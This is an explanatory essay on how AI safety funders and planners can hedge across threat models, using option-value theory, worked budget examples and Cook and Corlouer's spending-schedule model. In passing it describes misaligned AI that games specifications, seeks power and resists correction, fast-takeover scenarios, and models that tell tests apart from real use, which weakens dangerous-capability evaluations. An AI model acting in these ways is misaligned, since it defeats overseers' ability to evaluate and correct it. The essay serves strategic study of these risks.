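# Adaptive planning, option value and preset triggers in AI safety strategy

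## Why AI safety plans have to change as evidence arrives

Adaptive planning is a way of making decisions under uncertainty. The planner acts on present knowledge, watches for signs that the plan rests on a mistake, and decides in advance how to change the plan if those signs appear. This approach is appealing in AI safety because people in the field disagree about what form serious harm from AI will take and how soon it will come, and money or careers spent on preventing one kind of catastrophe may do little to prevent another.

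Much of the field is concerned with misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues something other than what its developers or users want. In specification gaming, a developer rewards a model for a measurable stand-in for the real aim, and the model learns to score well on that instead. In goal misgeneralization, a model learns a goal that matches the developer's intention throughout training but departs from it in new circumstances. Either fault is a nuisance in a weak system, but researchers worry most about systems capable enough to act on the wrong goal and resist correction.

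A threat model is an account of how AI would cause a catastrophe: by what steps, through whom and how fast. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of such accounts, includes a category in which the two training faults just described lead to misaligned AI that seeks power. The reviewers weighed each account by how much it helped them think up and rank research projects, which is the main practical use of a threat model. A person, team or funder can use one to decide which agenda, or line of safety research or policy work, deserves their effort. They can estimate how long they have from AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI with transformative effects will arrive. A timeline is best given as a probability distribution, since a single year leaves out most of what the estimator believes.

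### Fast takeover, gradual loss of control and misuse

In a fast takeover, misaligned AI gains decisive power within weeks or months, usually after AI begins to speed up AI research. This creates a feedback loop in which better AI finds better ways of building AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must multiply researchers' labour to double the pace of AI progress. A model's capability depends on the computing power used in training and the quality of the methods, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, new methods have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase four to nine times. Cotra puts the figure needed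 today at around ten, with wide uncertainty, because good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on whether AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of finding the remaining ideas.

Humans could gradually lose control without a runaway loop or an AI that seeks power, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they cannot function without them. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI replaces most human work, that dependence weakens. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care whether its citizens feel represented, and companies that no longer need workers can spend their growing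 wealth on influencing the state. Attempts to fix this can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if governments support people who have lost their wages, those people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

The remedies therefore lie mostly outside the model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a pathway from general AI capabilities through lost jobs to lost autonomy, in which most of the risk management falls to the institutions that absorb AI into society. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of a gradual loss of human influence and identifies their shared assumption that technological progress continues without interruption while that influence declines.

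In catastrophic misuse, a person or group that intends harm uses AI to gain the ability to cause it, for example by getting help to make a biological weapon. This can happen even when the model does exactly what its user asks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025. They did so after pre-release tests left open the possibility that the models could give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

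### What $10 million should buy

Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend and knows for certain which of the three accounts is true. The table shows one reasonable way to split the money under each account. The lines of work come from the literature, but the sums are illustrative.

| Line of work ($ million) | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of control | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for misalignment and keeping misaligned models in check | 5 | 1 | 0 |
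| Measuring how much AI speeds up research inside AI companies | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Measuring and protecting human influence in the economy, law and politics | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Attacking and repairing safeguards against help with weapons | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Independent evaluators and technical staff for governments | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The third line would fund the kind of work that Kulveit and colleagues propose: tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of large corporate decisions that AI makes, designing taxes on AI revenue, and building faster and sturdier democratic procedures. The fourth resembles a project in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built an automated system to find ways past its filters against chemical and biological weapons requests, and compared the results with those of outsiders it had paid to try the same.

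A foundation that spends everything on the fast-takeover plan, and then finds itself in a world of gradual loss of control, has put $4 million of its $10 million where it would now want it. If misuse turns out to be the danger, the figure is $3 million. Dividing the money equally among the three plans gives a match of between $5.3 million and $6 million whichever account is true. That removes the worst outcomes, but if the three accounts are equally likely the average is $5.7 million, the same as for the foundation that bet everything on fast takeover. The average improves if the foundation spends $3 million on the line that all three plans share, learns which account is true, and only then spends the rest. (Matching dollars is a crude measure of value, since the first grant in a neglected area often achieves more than the tenth in a crowded one.)

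This is the intuition behind option value, the extra expected value of keeping a choice open until more is known. That value depends on the foundation learning the answer while the remaining $7 million can still do some good, and the arithmetic assumes both.

### Why the evidence does not settle the matter

Some of the disagreement about timing arises because people use the same words for different things, and better definitions would help. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a large survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines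 and risk.

They trace part of this to three views of what happens after AI reaches human level. On the gradual view, AI will speed up its own development slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with visible effects at each stage before the next begins. On the rapid view, this feedback loop could compress years of progress into months or weeks inside a company before outsiders notice much. On the third view, bottlenecks in hardware, data or theory will hold progress back for a decade or more, even after AI can do all of the research. Planning to watch and adjust is reasonable on the gradual view, but people who hold the rapid view have much less reason to expect that they will have the chance.

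Sarma and colleagues think the most direct evidence would be the share of AI research that AI performs. Companies keep most of that data private. A rising share is also open to different interpretations, since it might mean that a takeoff is approaching or only that more AI work is now needed to sustain the old pace of progress.

The closest outside look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and it had access to the company's internal data. According to the summary in Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI assistance accounts for roughly 80% of the present acceleration. On November 10, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold in its safety policy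 for a doubling of progress through AI. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on the models it expects to build and its overall pace, not on what current models had shown.

AI is now speeding up AI research at one of the leading companies, but the people closest to the data still cannot say exactly by how much. Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of it had several plausible readings, and that researchers on both sides remain quite unsure how to combine it. More access would help outsiders but seems unlikely to produce agreement by itself.

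Evidence can also arrive late, and each threat model has its own way of delaying it:

- In the case of AI-driven research, a company may pass a warning level before anyone recognises it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 were already past the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, so the delay probably did no harm. A similar delay with more dangerous models might.
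- Gradual loss of control may never produce a clear alarm. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the economy could look healthy by the usual measures while people lose their say in it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same difficulty for armed forces, where small reductions in human control might escape notice until commanders have already given up their authority.
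- Tests for dangerous abilities, including those that matter for misuse, have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often tell a test apart from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

A government that acts early on AI risks may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Their report describes the dilemma but makes no policy recommendations.

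### Capacity, signposts and triggers

People who want to stay flexible have three main tools. One is general-purpose capacity, meaning people, money, tools and institutions that are useful under many threat models. Every plan in the table funds some of it. Sarma and colleagues' examples are technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and standing forums for international coordination. They expect such investments to last because none of them depends on AI taking a particular form.

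A signpost is an observable sign of whether an assumption behind a plan is holding. If a plan assumes slow AI progress, one signpost is the share of AI research that AI performs. If it assumes that people will keep their economic bargaining power, an obvious signpost is labour's share of GDP.

A trigger is a condition set in advance that calls for a stated action or a review once it is met. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who count on longer timelines should revise their assumptions once AI can finish software projects of several weeks on its own, or once it automates more than half of AI research. They are wary of more automatic responses. AI systems passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and none of these milestones alone changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to specify ahead of time, and people argue about what they mean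 when the moment comes. The argument for setting triggers anyway is that people who wait until then to decide may do so under commercial or political pressure, which triggers are meant to prevent.

What a user can do with these tools depends on what that user controls:

- Funders can change which agendas receive grants and how much money to hold in reserve. They cannot see inside AI companies, so they mostly rely on signposts that others publish.
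- AI companies can change what they train, what they release, how they use models internally and what safeguards they apply. They also have the best view of the evidence. Many have made if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated safety measure if an AI system reaches a stated capability.
- Governments can pass laws, build their own teams of evaluators and negotiate with other governments, usually slowly.
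- Individual researchers can change agenda, employer or skills. They have no budget to hold back, but they can choose training that remains useful if their present threat model turns out to be wrong.

Different decisions should depend on different kinds of evidence. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on a model's demonstrated capabilities and apply them before deployment, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Governments can base jobs policies on measured effects on employment and wages, but much of the legislative and administrative work has to be done beforehand, since retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up.

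### What cannot wait

The main difficulty with staying flexible is that some work is useful only if it starts early, even though later decisions can draw on better information. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make this argument for a world in which AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They ask the reader to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 running ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Human thought, negotiation and institutional calendars would not speed up with the technology.

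Under those conditions, postponing a decision may mean never making it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people could leave some problems to future AI advisers, provided those advisers are trustworthy. Other problems would come up before such advisers exist, or have solutions that take too long to put in place. An agreement to share power, for instance, is easier to reach while nobody knows who will end up holding it. They also want planners to be ready to adapt, so they disagree with people who prefer to wait mainly about which choices can wait, and much less about whether flexibility is good.

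The usual argument for preparing early is that unnecessary preparation does far less harm than a catastrophe nobody prepared for. Sarma and colleagues largely accept this argument, but they note that, taken to extremes, it can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. They also concede that building general-purpose capacity does not solve the timing problem, because many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time if the shortest credible timelines are right. They therefore advise planners to begin at once, starting with whatever they can finish quickly.

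## What decision theory says about waiting and committing

Long before anyone funded AI safety, economists studied when it is better to delay a decision, starting with land use. A government may have to decide whether to let a developer clear a forest without knowing how much later generations will value it. If the government waits, it can still allow the clearing in ten years, whereas clearing the forest now is permanent. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can be a reason to restrict development, and Henry (1974) developed the same idea in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Even a government that is neutral about risk and cares only about average outcomes should put some value on being able to decide later.

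### The two-period formula

Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. A planner decides today whether to develop a piece of land, and by the start of the second period the planner knows how valuable it is in its natural state. Let P be the second-period value of preserving the land and D the second-period value of having developed it. A planner who has waited can look at both and take the larger. A planner who must settle the second-period choice today can only compare averages. The difference between the two is the option value:

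option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

E is the expected value, the probability-weighted average. Option value is never negative, because choosing the best action separately in each case cannot do worse than choosing one action for all of them. It is zero if the same action is best in every case, since the information would not change the choice.

*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) builds a theory of business investment on similar reasoning. A firm that can build a factory now or later holds something like a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a simple example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and the firm discounts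 future money at 10% a year. The factory is worth $1,100 on average, so building it today yields an expected profit of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit in today's money is $386, so being able to wait is worth $86.

That $86 is the gain from knowing the price minus the loss from delay. If the firm waited a year and then built the factory whatever the price, it would lose a year's sales but save a year's interest on the $800, leaving it about $27 worse off than if it had built today. Knowing the price, however, lets it avoid building a factory that would be worth only $550, and being able to avoid that is worth about $114 today. Subtracting the $27 from the $114 gives the $86, allowing for rounding.

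Economists have used "option value" for both figures. Fisher argued that the environmental and investment versions are formally equivalent, but the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, cites later work by Traeger that found them to be related but distinct. Older environmental papers also use the term for a third concept, which depends on risk aversion and can be negative. The quantity that came to $114 can never be negative, but the net gain from waiting can. In Pindyck's example, the net gain is negative if the factory costs less than $642, so the firm should then build at once. Showing that an AI safety decision has option value therefore does not show that waiting is better.

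### When waiting pays

Three conditions have to hold before waiting is worth much.

Fisher notes that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime. In Arrow and Fisher's model of land development, the information comes with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". Some information about AI also arrives this way. For example, a foundation can learn how fast models are improving without funding any safety research. But researchers mostly find out whether a method of controlling models works by trying it, so a funder who waits for that kind of evidence without paying for any of the work may never get it.

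**The choice must be hard to reverse.** If Pindyck's firm could sell the factory back for $800, it would have no reason to wait. His real examples are only partly irreversible. A steel company can sell its plant, but only to another steel company, which will not pay much if demand for steel has collapsed. Hiring is partly irreversible because recruiting, training and dismissing people costs money. Research agendas seem closest to hiring, since a team that changes agenda cannot recover the salaries it has spent but keeps some of the skills. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* makes the general point that reversibility is a matter of degree, and so is the option value kept by delaying.

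The less time there is to delay and the more harm delay does, the less irreversibility should affect the decision. Pindyck mentions a firm whose competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one, and a firm whose patent is about to expire. Neither has much use for the option to wait.

The size of option value varies a great deal. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. At Clear Lake in Iowa, researchers estimated from a survey of only 158 people that reluctance to commit before learning more came to over 75% of what people would pay for cleaner water. The Costa Rican result seems the more useful warning for AI safety planners, who could easily focus on the value of flexibility when their estimates of what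 each agenda would achieve are much less reliable.

### When waiting is itself irreversible

Doing nothing can also have effects that cannot be undone. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes two kinds of irreversibility in pollution policy. If a government makes power companies install equipment to cut emissions, they cannot recover the money if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. If the government does nothing and the pollution stays in the air for a century, nobody can recover the clean air, which is a reason to act early. Both effects disappear without uncertainty, because a planner who knew the future would not later regret the decision.

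Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs one way. Calling a harm irreversible therefore does not settle whether to "wait and learn" or "act, then learn". Sunstein proposes that regulators who face an irreversible loss of unknown size should be willing to pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it. Paying today for the ability to test AI models would buy this kind of flexibility if it let a government block a dangerous release later.

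Climate economists' answers about which irreversibility is larger depend on what they include in their models. In one study that Pindyck reviews, Kolstad found that only the sunk cost of cutting emissions mattered, because temperatures change slowly enough that governments could always cut a little more later. Pindyck's own models also favoured a higher threshold for acting, but those models left out catastrophes. Models that include them can justify earlier and stricter policy, but only if the chance of catastrophe depends strongly on how much greenhouse gas has built up. In Clarke and Reed's model, a catastrophe permanently reduces welfare to zero. The best policy in that model is to pollute less if the probability of catastrophe rises steeply enough with pollution, but to pollute more now and enjoy the benefits if the probability is the same whatever people do.

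Kolstad's reason for waiting was that damage builds up slowly and leaves room to correct course. People who expect a fast AI takeover believe roughly the opposite. The case for early safety work also depends on that work changing the probability of catastrophe. If someone thinks a takeover is very likely whatever researchers do, its irreversibility does not give them a reason to fund research early.

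### Two agendas and two possible worlds

Suppose a funder must choose between two agendas. Agenda A, perhaps methods for controlling misaligned models inside AI companies, is worth 100 if the world is heading for a fast takeover and nothing otherwise. Agenda B, perhaps institutions that protect people's economic and political influence, is worth 100 in a slow world and nothing in a fast one. The probability of the fast world is 0.4. The numbers are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

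Committing to A is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40, and committing to B is worth 60. If the funder could learn which world it is in without any loss from the delay, it would always choose correctly and get 100. The option value is then 100 − 60 = 40, which is the most that waiting can gain.

In practice a late start loses something. Let λ be the share of A's value that is left after a late start, and suppose that late B keeps 0.9 of its value. Waiting for the evidence and then starting the right agenda is worth

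0.4 × 100λ + 0.6 × 90 = 40λ + 54

At λ = 0.8 this comes to 86, well above the 60 from committing to B. At λ = 0.1 it is 58, slightly below, and the two are equal at λ = 0.15. A low λ describes a takeover in which a new research programme has almost no time to produce anything once the signs are clear.

The funder can also start A now and switch to B if the evidence points to a slow world. That plan gets A's full value in the fast world and late B's value in the slow one, so it is worth 40 + 54 = 94 whatever λ is. Starting with B and switching to A is worth 60 + 40λ. The table compares all five plans.

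| Plan | Late A keeps 0.8, late B keeps 0.9 | Late A keeps 0.1, late B keeps 0.9 | Late A keeps 0.1, late B keeps 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to A | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Commit to B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait, then start the right agenda | 86 | 58 | 22 |
| Start A, switch to B if the world is slow | 94 | 94 | 58 |
| Start B, switch to A if the world is fast | 92 | 64 | 64 |

In the last column, B loses most of its value if it starts late. The value of starting with A then falls to 58, so the funder should begin with B even though A would be nearly worthless if it started late.

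Waiting is never the best plan in the table because the funder can work on A, drop it, and still have its whole budget for B. Suppose the first stage uses up a quarter of the budget and late work is worth proportionately less. In the first column, starting with A is then worth 80.5 and starting with B 84, so waiting is best at 86. In the second column, starting with A still beats waiting by 80.5 to 58. Holding money back therefore makes sense when early work is expensive and a late start loses little under either agenda.

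### What the example leaves out

The table's most important omission is misleading evidence. It assumes that the funder eventually learns the truth. Suppose the evidence points to the right world only 70% of the time. At λ = 0.8, waiting is then worth 0.7 × 86, or about 60, which is what the funder would get by ignoring the evidence and committing to B. Starting with A and following the evidence is worth about 66. Moderately unreliable evidence is therefore enough to eliminate most of the gain from flexibility.

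The errors may also be mostly in one direction, because on the rapid view that Sarma and colleagues describe, outsiders might see little of the change while it is happening. If a fast world looks slow half the time and a slow world never looks fast, starting with A and then following the evidence is worth 74. If a fast world always looks slow, the plan is worth 54, less than B alone, and the funder would drop A shortly before it was needed. A funder who worries about this should be slow to close A down completely, even when the signs are reassuring.

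Splitting the money is another way to limit the damage. The example makes splitting pointless unless evidence arrives, because each agenda's value rises in a straight line with spending. With diminishing returns this changes. If value grows with the square root of spending, so that four times the money does twice as much good, the best fixed split puts about 31% into A and 69% into B. That is worth 72 without any evidence at all. (Formal models of how fast safety funders should spend take this further, over many years.)

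The example also has only one decision maker, and a real funder should care about what others will do. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that, all else being equal, people should prefer to work sooner and to work on risks that might come early, because the timing of each risk is uncertain, returns diminish, and more people are expected to join later. If AI arrives late, many others will have had time to help, but if it arrives early, the few people already working will have done most of the work. The paper therefore suggests that the field may underinvest in scenarios where AI comes soon, even if those scenarios are relatively unlikely. This argument is separate from option value because it would hold even if nobody learned anything new, though it weakens as the field grows.

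### Is it easier to move from short timelines to long ones?

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* applies option value to the choice between work that is useful if AI arrives soon and work that is useful later. Delaney argues that moving from short-timeline work to long-timeline work is easier than the reverse, because if timelines are long, people have time to make a new plan.

In the example, this is the claim that late B keeps more of its value than late A. Starting with A beats starting with B whenever

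(chance of slow world) × (value B loses by starting late) < (chance of fast world) × (value A loses by starting late)

If B keeps 0.9 of its value when started late and A keeps 0.1, starting with A is better as long as the fast world has a probability above 10%. So if Delaney is right about the asymmetry, it is reasonable to begin with short-timeline work even while believing that short timelines are unlikely. The case for this is weaker if A also loses little by starting late. If late A keeps 0.8, starting with A is better only when the fast world has a probability above one third.

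Delaney makes a large exception for long-timeline plans, such as community building, that need many years of work in sequence. If B keeps only 0.3 of its value when started late, starting with A is better only if the fast world is more than about 44% likely, and in the example it is 40% likely. The asymmetry therefore seems to hold for some pairs of agendas and not others. A researcher who leaves short-timeline work to write about unemployment insurance may lose only a year or two, while one who leaves it to help build a new research field or a coalition for a treaty is starting many years of slow work.

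A slow world would also be hard to recognise in practice, because the main evidence for it would be things failing to happen. A fast takeover would at least produce events, though people might not see them. Someone who believes every year that a takeover could be two years away will put off B every year, and after ten years may find that B was the right agenda all along and has lost most of its value. Someone who plans to start with A could guard against this by setting a date in advance for moving some effort to B.

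Delaney finds the reasons for acting on shorter timelines "a bit stronger" overall and tentatively suggests focusing on roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which one gives AI a 30% chance of having arrived. This suggestion rests on several considerations besides option value. The best focus also depends on the person. People inside leading AI companies should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they agree on the probabilities, because the students will have little influence for years.

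### Ord on which work to do early

The loss from starting late depends on the kind of work. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the main reasons in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay on threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. He begins with a reason to delay, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what it will look like or how to stop it. Someone might spend a decade on the safety of self-improving AI and then discover that policy mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. So, other things being equal, an hour of work is worth more the later it is done.

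Four effects push the other way:

- Course setting is work on where the whole effort should be heading. If people are building up the wrong kind of expertise, it is better to find out early, before they have built much of it.
- Self-improvement means lasting gains in ability that cost little to maintain, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation. The earlier someone makes the gain, the longer they can use it.
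- Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord's examples are investing money and building a movement, and he thinks an early hour of movement building could plausibly produce a hundred hours later on. He adds that growing too fast might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.
- Serial depth applies to work with stages that have to follow one another, as the floors of a skyscraper do. Adding people doesn't help much if each stage must wait for the one before.

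Ord is least sure about serial depth. The business examples he knows of involve delays of a couple of years at most, and he doesn't know how far ahead a long chain of research would have to start. This matters for Delaney's exception, because if most chains take only two or three years, starting long-timeline work late may do little harm. Growth is the stronger reason to start community building early, since a movement that begins ten years late misses ten years of compounding.

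In 2014 Ord advised favouring course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade, and leaving most direct research on particular risks for later. Nearsightedness affects flexible resources such as money and influence least, because people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. These are order-of-magnitude guesses, not based on data.

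He also allowed for exceptions, since some early research is necessary to find out whether a risk is credible, to win academic respect for the subject, or to give a movement something to gather around. He thought such research was valuable early mainly because it helps with course setting or growth. A commenter replying to the essay in 2014 gave direct work more credit, arguing that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do research, while people who only talk about it attract talkers. The commenter also thought that concrete work teaches things that planning cannot. Such learning by doing, which Arrow and Fisher's model leaves out, weakens the case for postponing direct research.

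In January 2026 an editor of the forum where Ord had posted the essay asked readers whether the community had divided its effort well since then. One reply favoured spending more on community growth and less on research, arguing that the field was still short of the talent and power that big problems need. Another relied on the view that people with short timelines had too much influence on the discussion. There were too few replies to test Ord's advice.

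The time left to prepare, one of the main inputs to Ord's 2014 analysis, has shrunk. He relied on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, he gave 2038 as his own median for AI capable of taking over the world and at least doubling the pace of science. That date is close to the survey's, but it is now only 12 years away. A movement that grows 20% a year becomes about 240 times larger in 30 years, if it never runs out of recruits, but only about nine times larger in 12. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem now that researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. Both changes make direct work more attractive than it was in 2014.

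Ord's median comes with wide uncertainty, which he discusses in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He told Wiblin that he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, and he thinks it could also be more than a decade away. He wants governments to hedge against early AI while starting on the institutions, treaties and technical approaches that may take many years. In the example, that means funding A and the slow-growing parts of B at the same time, and waiting only on the parts of B that can start late without losing much.

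## Calculated spending schedules for AI safety funders

Unlike the funder in the two-world example, who chose an agenda, received some evidence and chose again, a real funder sets a budget every year and earns a return on the money it holds back. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) calculated the best budget for each year until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. They concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. By their estimate, funders at the time were spending at most 3%.

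### The model step by step

A single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk, spends some of it on research and influence, and invests the rest. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is the degree of control over how companies develop AGI, whether through personal connections or laws.

Money, research and influence are stocks that change over time. With Cook's guesses for the constants filled in, the equations are:

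change in money = r × money − research spending − influence spending

change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × research

change in influence = (influence spending)^0.2 × influence^0.3 × c − 0.25 × influence

The return on money, r, starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. Spending is raised to the power of 0.3 for research and 0.2 for influence, so doubling a year's research budget buys only 23% more research, and doubling the influence budget buys 15% more influence. Research loses 3% of its value each year as it goes out of date. Influence loses half its value in under three years, because a developer that listens to the funder may lose its lead to one that does not. Existing influence makes it easier to gain more. The last term, c, stands for competition from others who want to shape AI. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would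 eventually buy 2% as much.

Because of the exponents on spending, steady work produces much more than bursts. A funder with $400 million for research would get about 6 units by spending it all in one year and about 30 by spending $40 million a year for ten years. Waiting until the $400 million had grown sixfold and then spending it all in one year would produce about 10.

Research and influence combine into preparedness, in a formula that lets one partly make up for a lack of the other:

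preparedness = (0.6 × research^0.3 + 0.4 × influence^0.3)^(1/0.3)

The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (preparedness − S₀)))

S₀ is the level of preparedness at which the chance is 50%, and l sets how steeply the curve rises. A bit more work helps a funder a lot in the middle of the curve, but little when the funder is badly prepared or already near the top.

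Since nobody knows when AGI will arrive, the funder averages over the possible dates. If p(t) is the probability density of arrival at time t, the funder chooses its spending to maximise

U = ∫ p(t) × (chance of success at t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

The last factor discounts the future by 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might make the work useless. The equations have no exact solution, so a computer searches for the best schedule and sometimes misses it. Users can change about 40 settings. Cook reports spending at least five minutes on each guess and "sometimes no more", and published the program so readers could enter their own.

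### How fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer ran nine cases, combining three median dates for AGI with three levels of difficulty. They define difficulty mainly by the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022. For each case, the table gives the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030, then the gain in U over a funder who always spends 4% a year, half on research and half on influence.

| Chance of success in 2022 | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
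|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 25% a year, gain 37.6% | 18% a year, gain 18.4% | 15% a year, gain 11.8% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% a year, gain 39.3% | 12% a year, gain 14.9% | 10% a year, gain 12.0% |
| Hard (4%) | 35% a year, gain 12.3% | 8% a year, gain 5.85% | 5% a year, gain 1.55% |

Some of the post's figures are inconsistent. For the hard case, it gives both 8% and 6% with a 2040 median, and 5%, 6.5% and 9% with a 2050 median. For medium difficulty and a 2040 median, the gain is 14.9% in the post's table but "around 30%" in its discussion. Another version of the post omits the 30%, so the table is probably right. The gains are relative, so a 39.3% gain would raise a 10% chance of success to about 14%.

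The best response to a harder problem is to spend faster if AGI is near and more slowly if it is far off. Slower spending probably helps in the second case because a funder on the flat lower part of the S-curve does better by letting its money grow until it can afford to reach the steep part. A funder with little time left cannot wait for that growth.

A month after publishing, Cook added a run that supports the 5% figure better than the 35% one. He drew nearly all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, rather than fixing them, and looked for the spending rate that did best on average. The best fixed rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results came from few samples. They imply that the 4% benchmark was close to the best fixed rate, so the practical advice in 2022 was that funders should spend perhaps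 twice as much as they were spending, and that only those confident AGI was close should spend much more.

### What a fire alarm changes

The nine cases assume that AGI arrives without notice. Cook and Corlouer also tried versions with a "fire alarm", a moment after which the funder knows when AGI will arrive and can spend part of its remaining money on last-minute work. If the funder gets six months' notice and spends 10% of its money in that time, U is 36% higher than with no alarm. If it gets a year's notice and spends 20%, U is 56% higher.

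In the model, a funder who can count on an alarm does best by spending more before it than a funder who can't. Cook and Corlouer suspect this is because an alarm works like a larger endowment. A richer funder in the model also spends faster, because it can reach the steep part of the S-curve sooner.

Their assumptions about the last months explain why keeping a reserve for that period does not justify leaving money idle until then. They expect the funder to spend only about a tenth of its capital in time, since it may doubt that the alarm is real and may be unable to sell its assets quickly. They also expect late money to buy little, because panic wastes effort and the most useful work may happen inside secure laboratories that outsiders cannot enter. Under their numbers, spending ten times as much during the alarm speeds up research by only 12%, while having twice as much research when the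 alarm sounds speeds it up by 23%. Late spending therefore depends on the teams and relationships that earlier money paid for. A funder also does not need to hold back much to keep a reserve. If its capital grows by 20% a year, it can spend 12% of it every year and still end up with more.

The sizes of the two gains are doubtful. A commenter on the post pointed out that the effect of late spending depends on the units in which the model counts money. Cook made late spending less productive by raising it to a smaller power. That works if $800 million enters as 800, but if it enters as 0.8 (billion), a smaller power makes the result larger. The main results avoid this problem because they leave out the alarm. The model also assumes that the funder never hears a false alarm or misses a real one, which is a strong assumption for a fast takeover.

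### Changing the schedule when timelines change

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the model to estimate how much a funder gains by adopting a new schedule after changing their mind between two forecasts. One has a median of 2027, and the other, from the forecasting site Metaculus, has a median of 2039. According to the post's summary, a funder who goes from near certainty in the 2039 forecast to near certainty in the 2027 forecast gains about 40%, and a funder who goes the other way gains about 20%. The post's worked examples give 35% and 20% in the main model, and 45% and 18% in an alternative model where the funder manages a stock of skills, people and trust and decides when to use it up on urgent work.

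At medium difficulty, spending too slowly is about twice as bad as spending too fast. If safety is hard, spending too fast seems to be worse. Cook writes that the funders who gain the most are those who were wrongly confident in short timelines and discover their mistake. They had been spending money that should have been left to grow.

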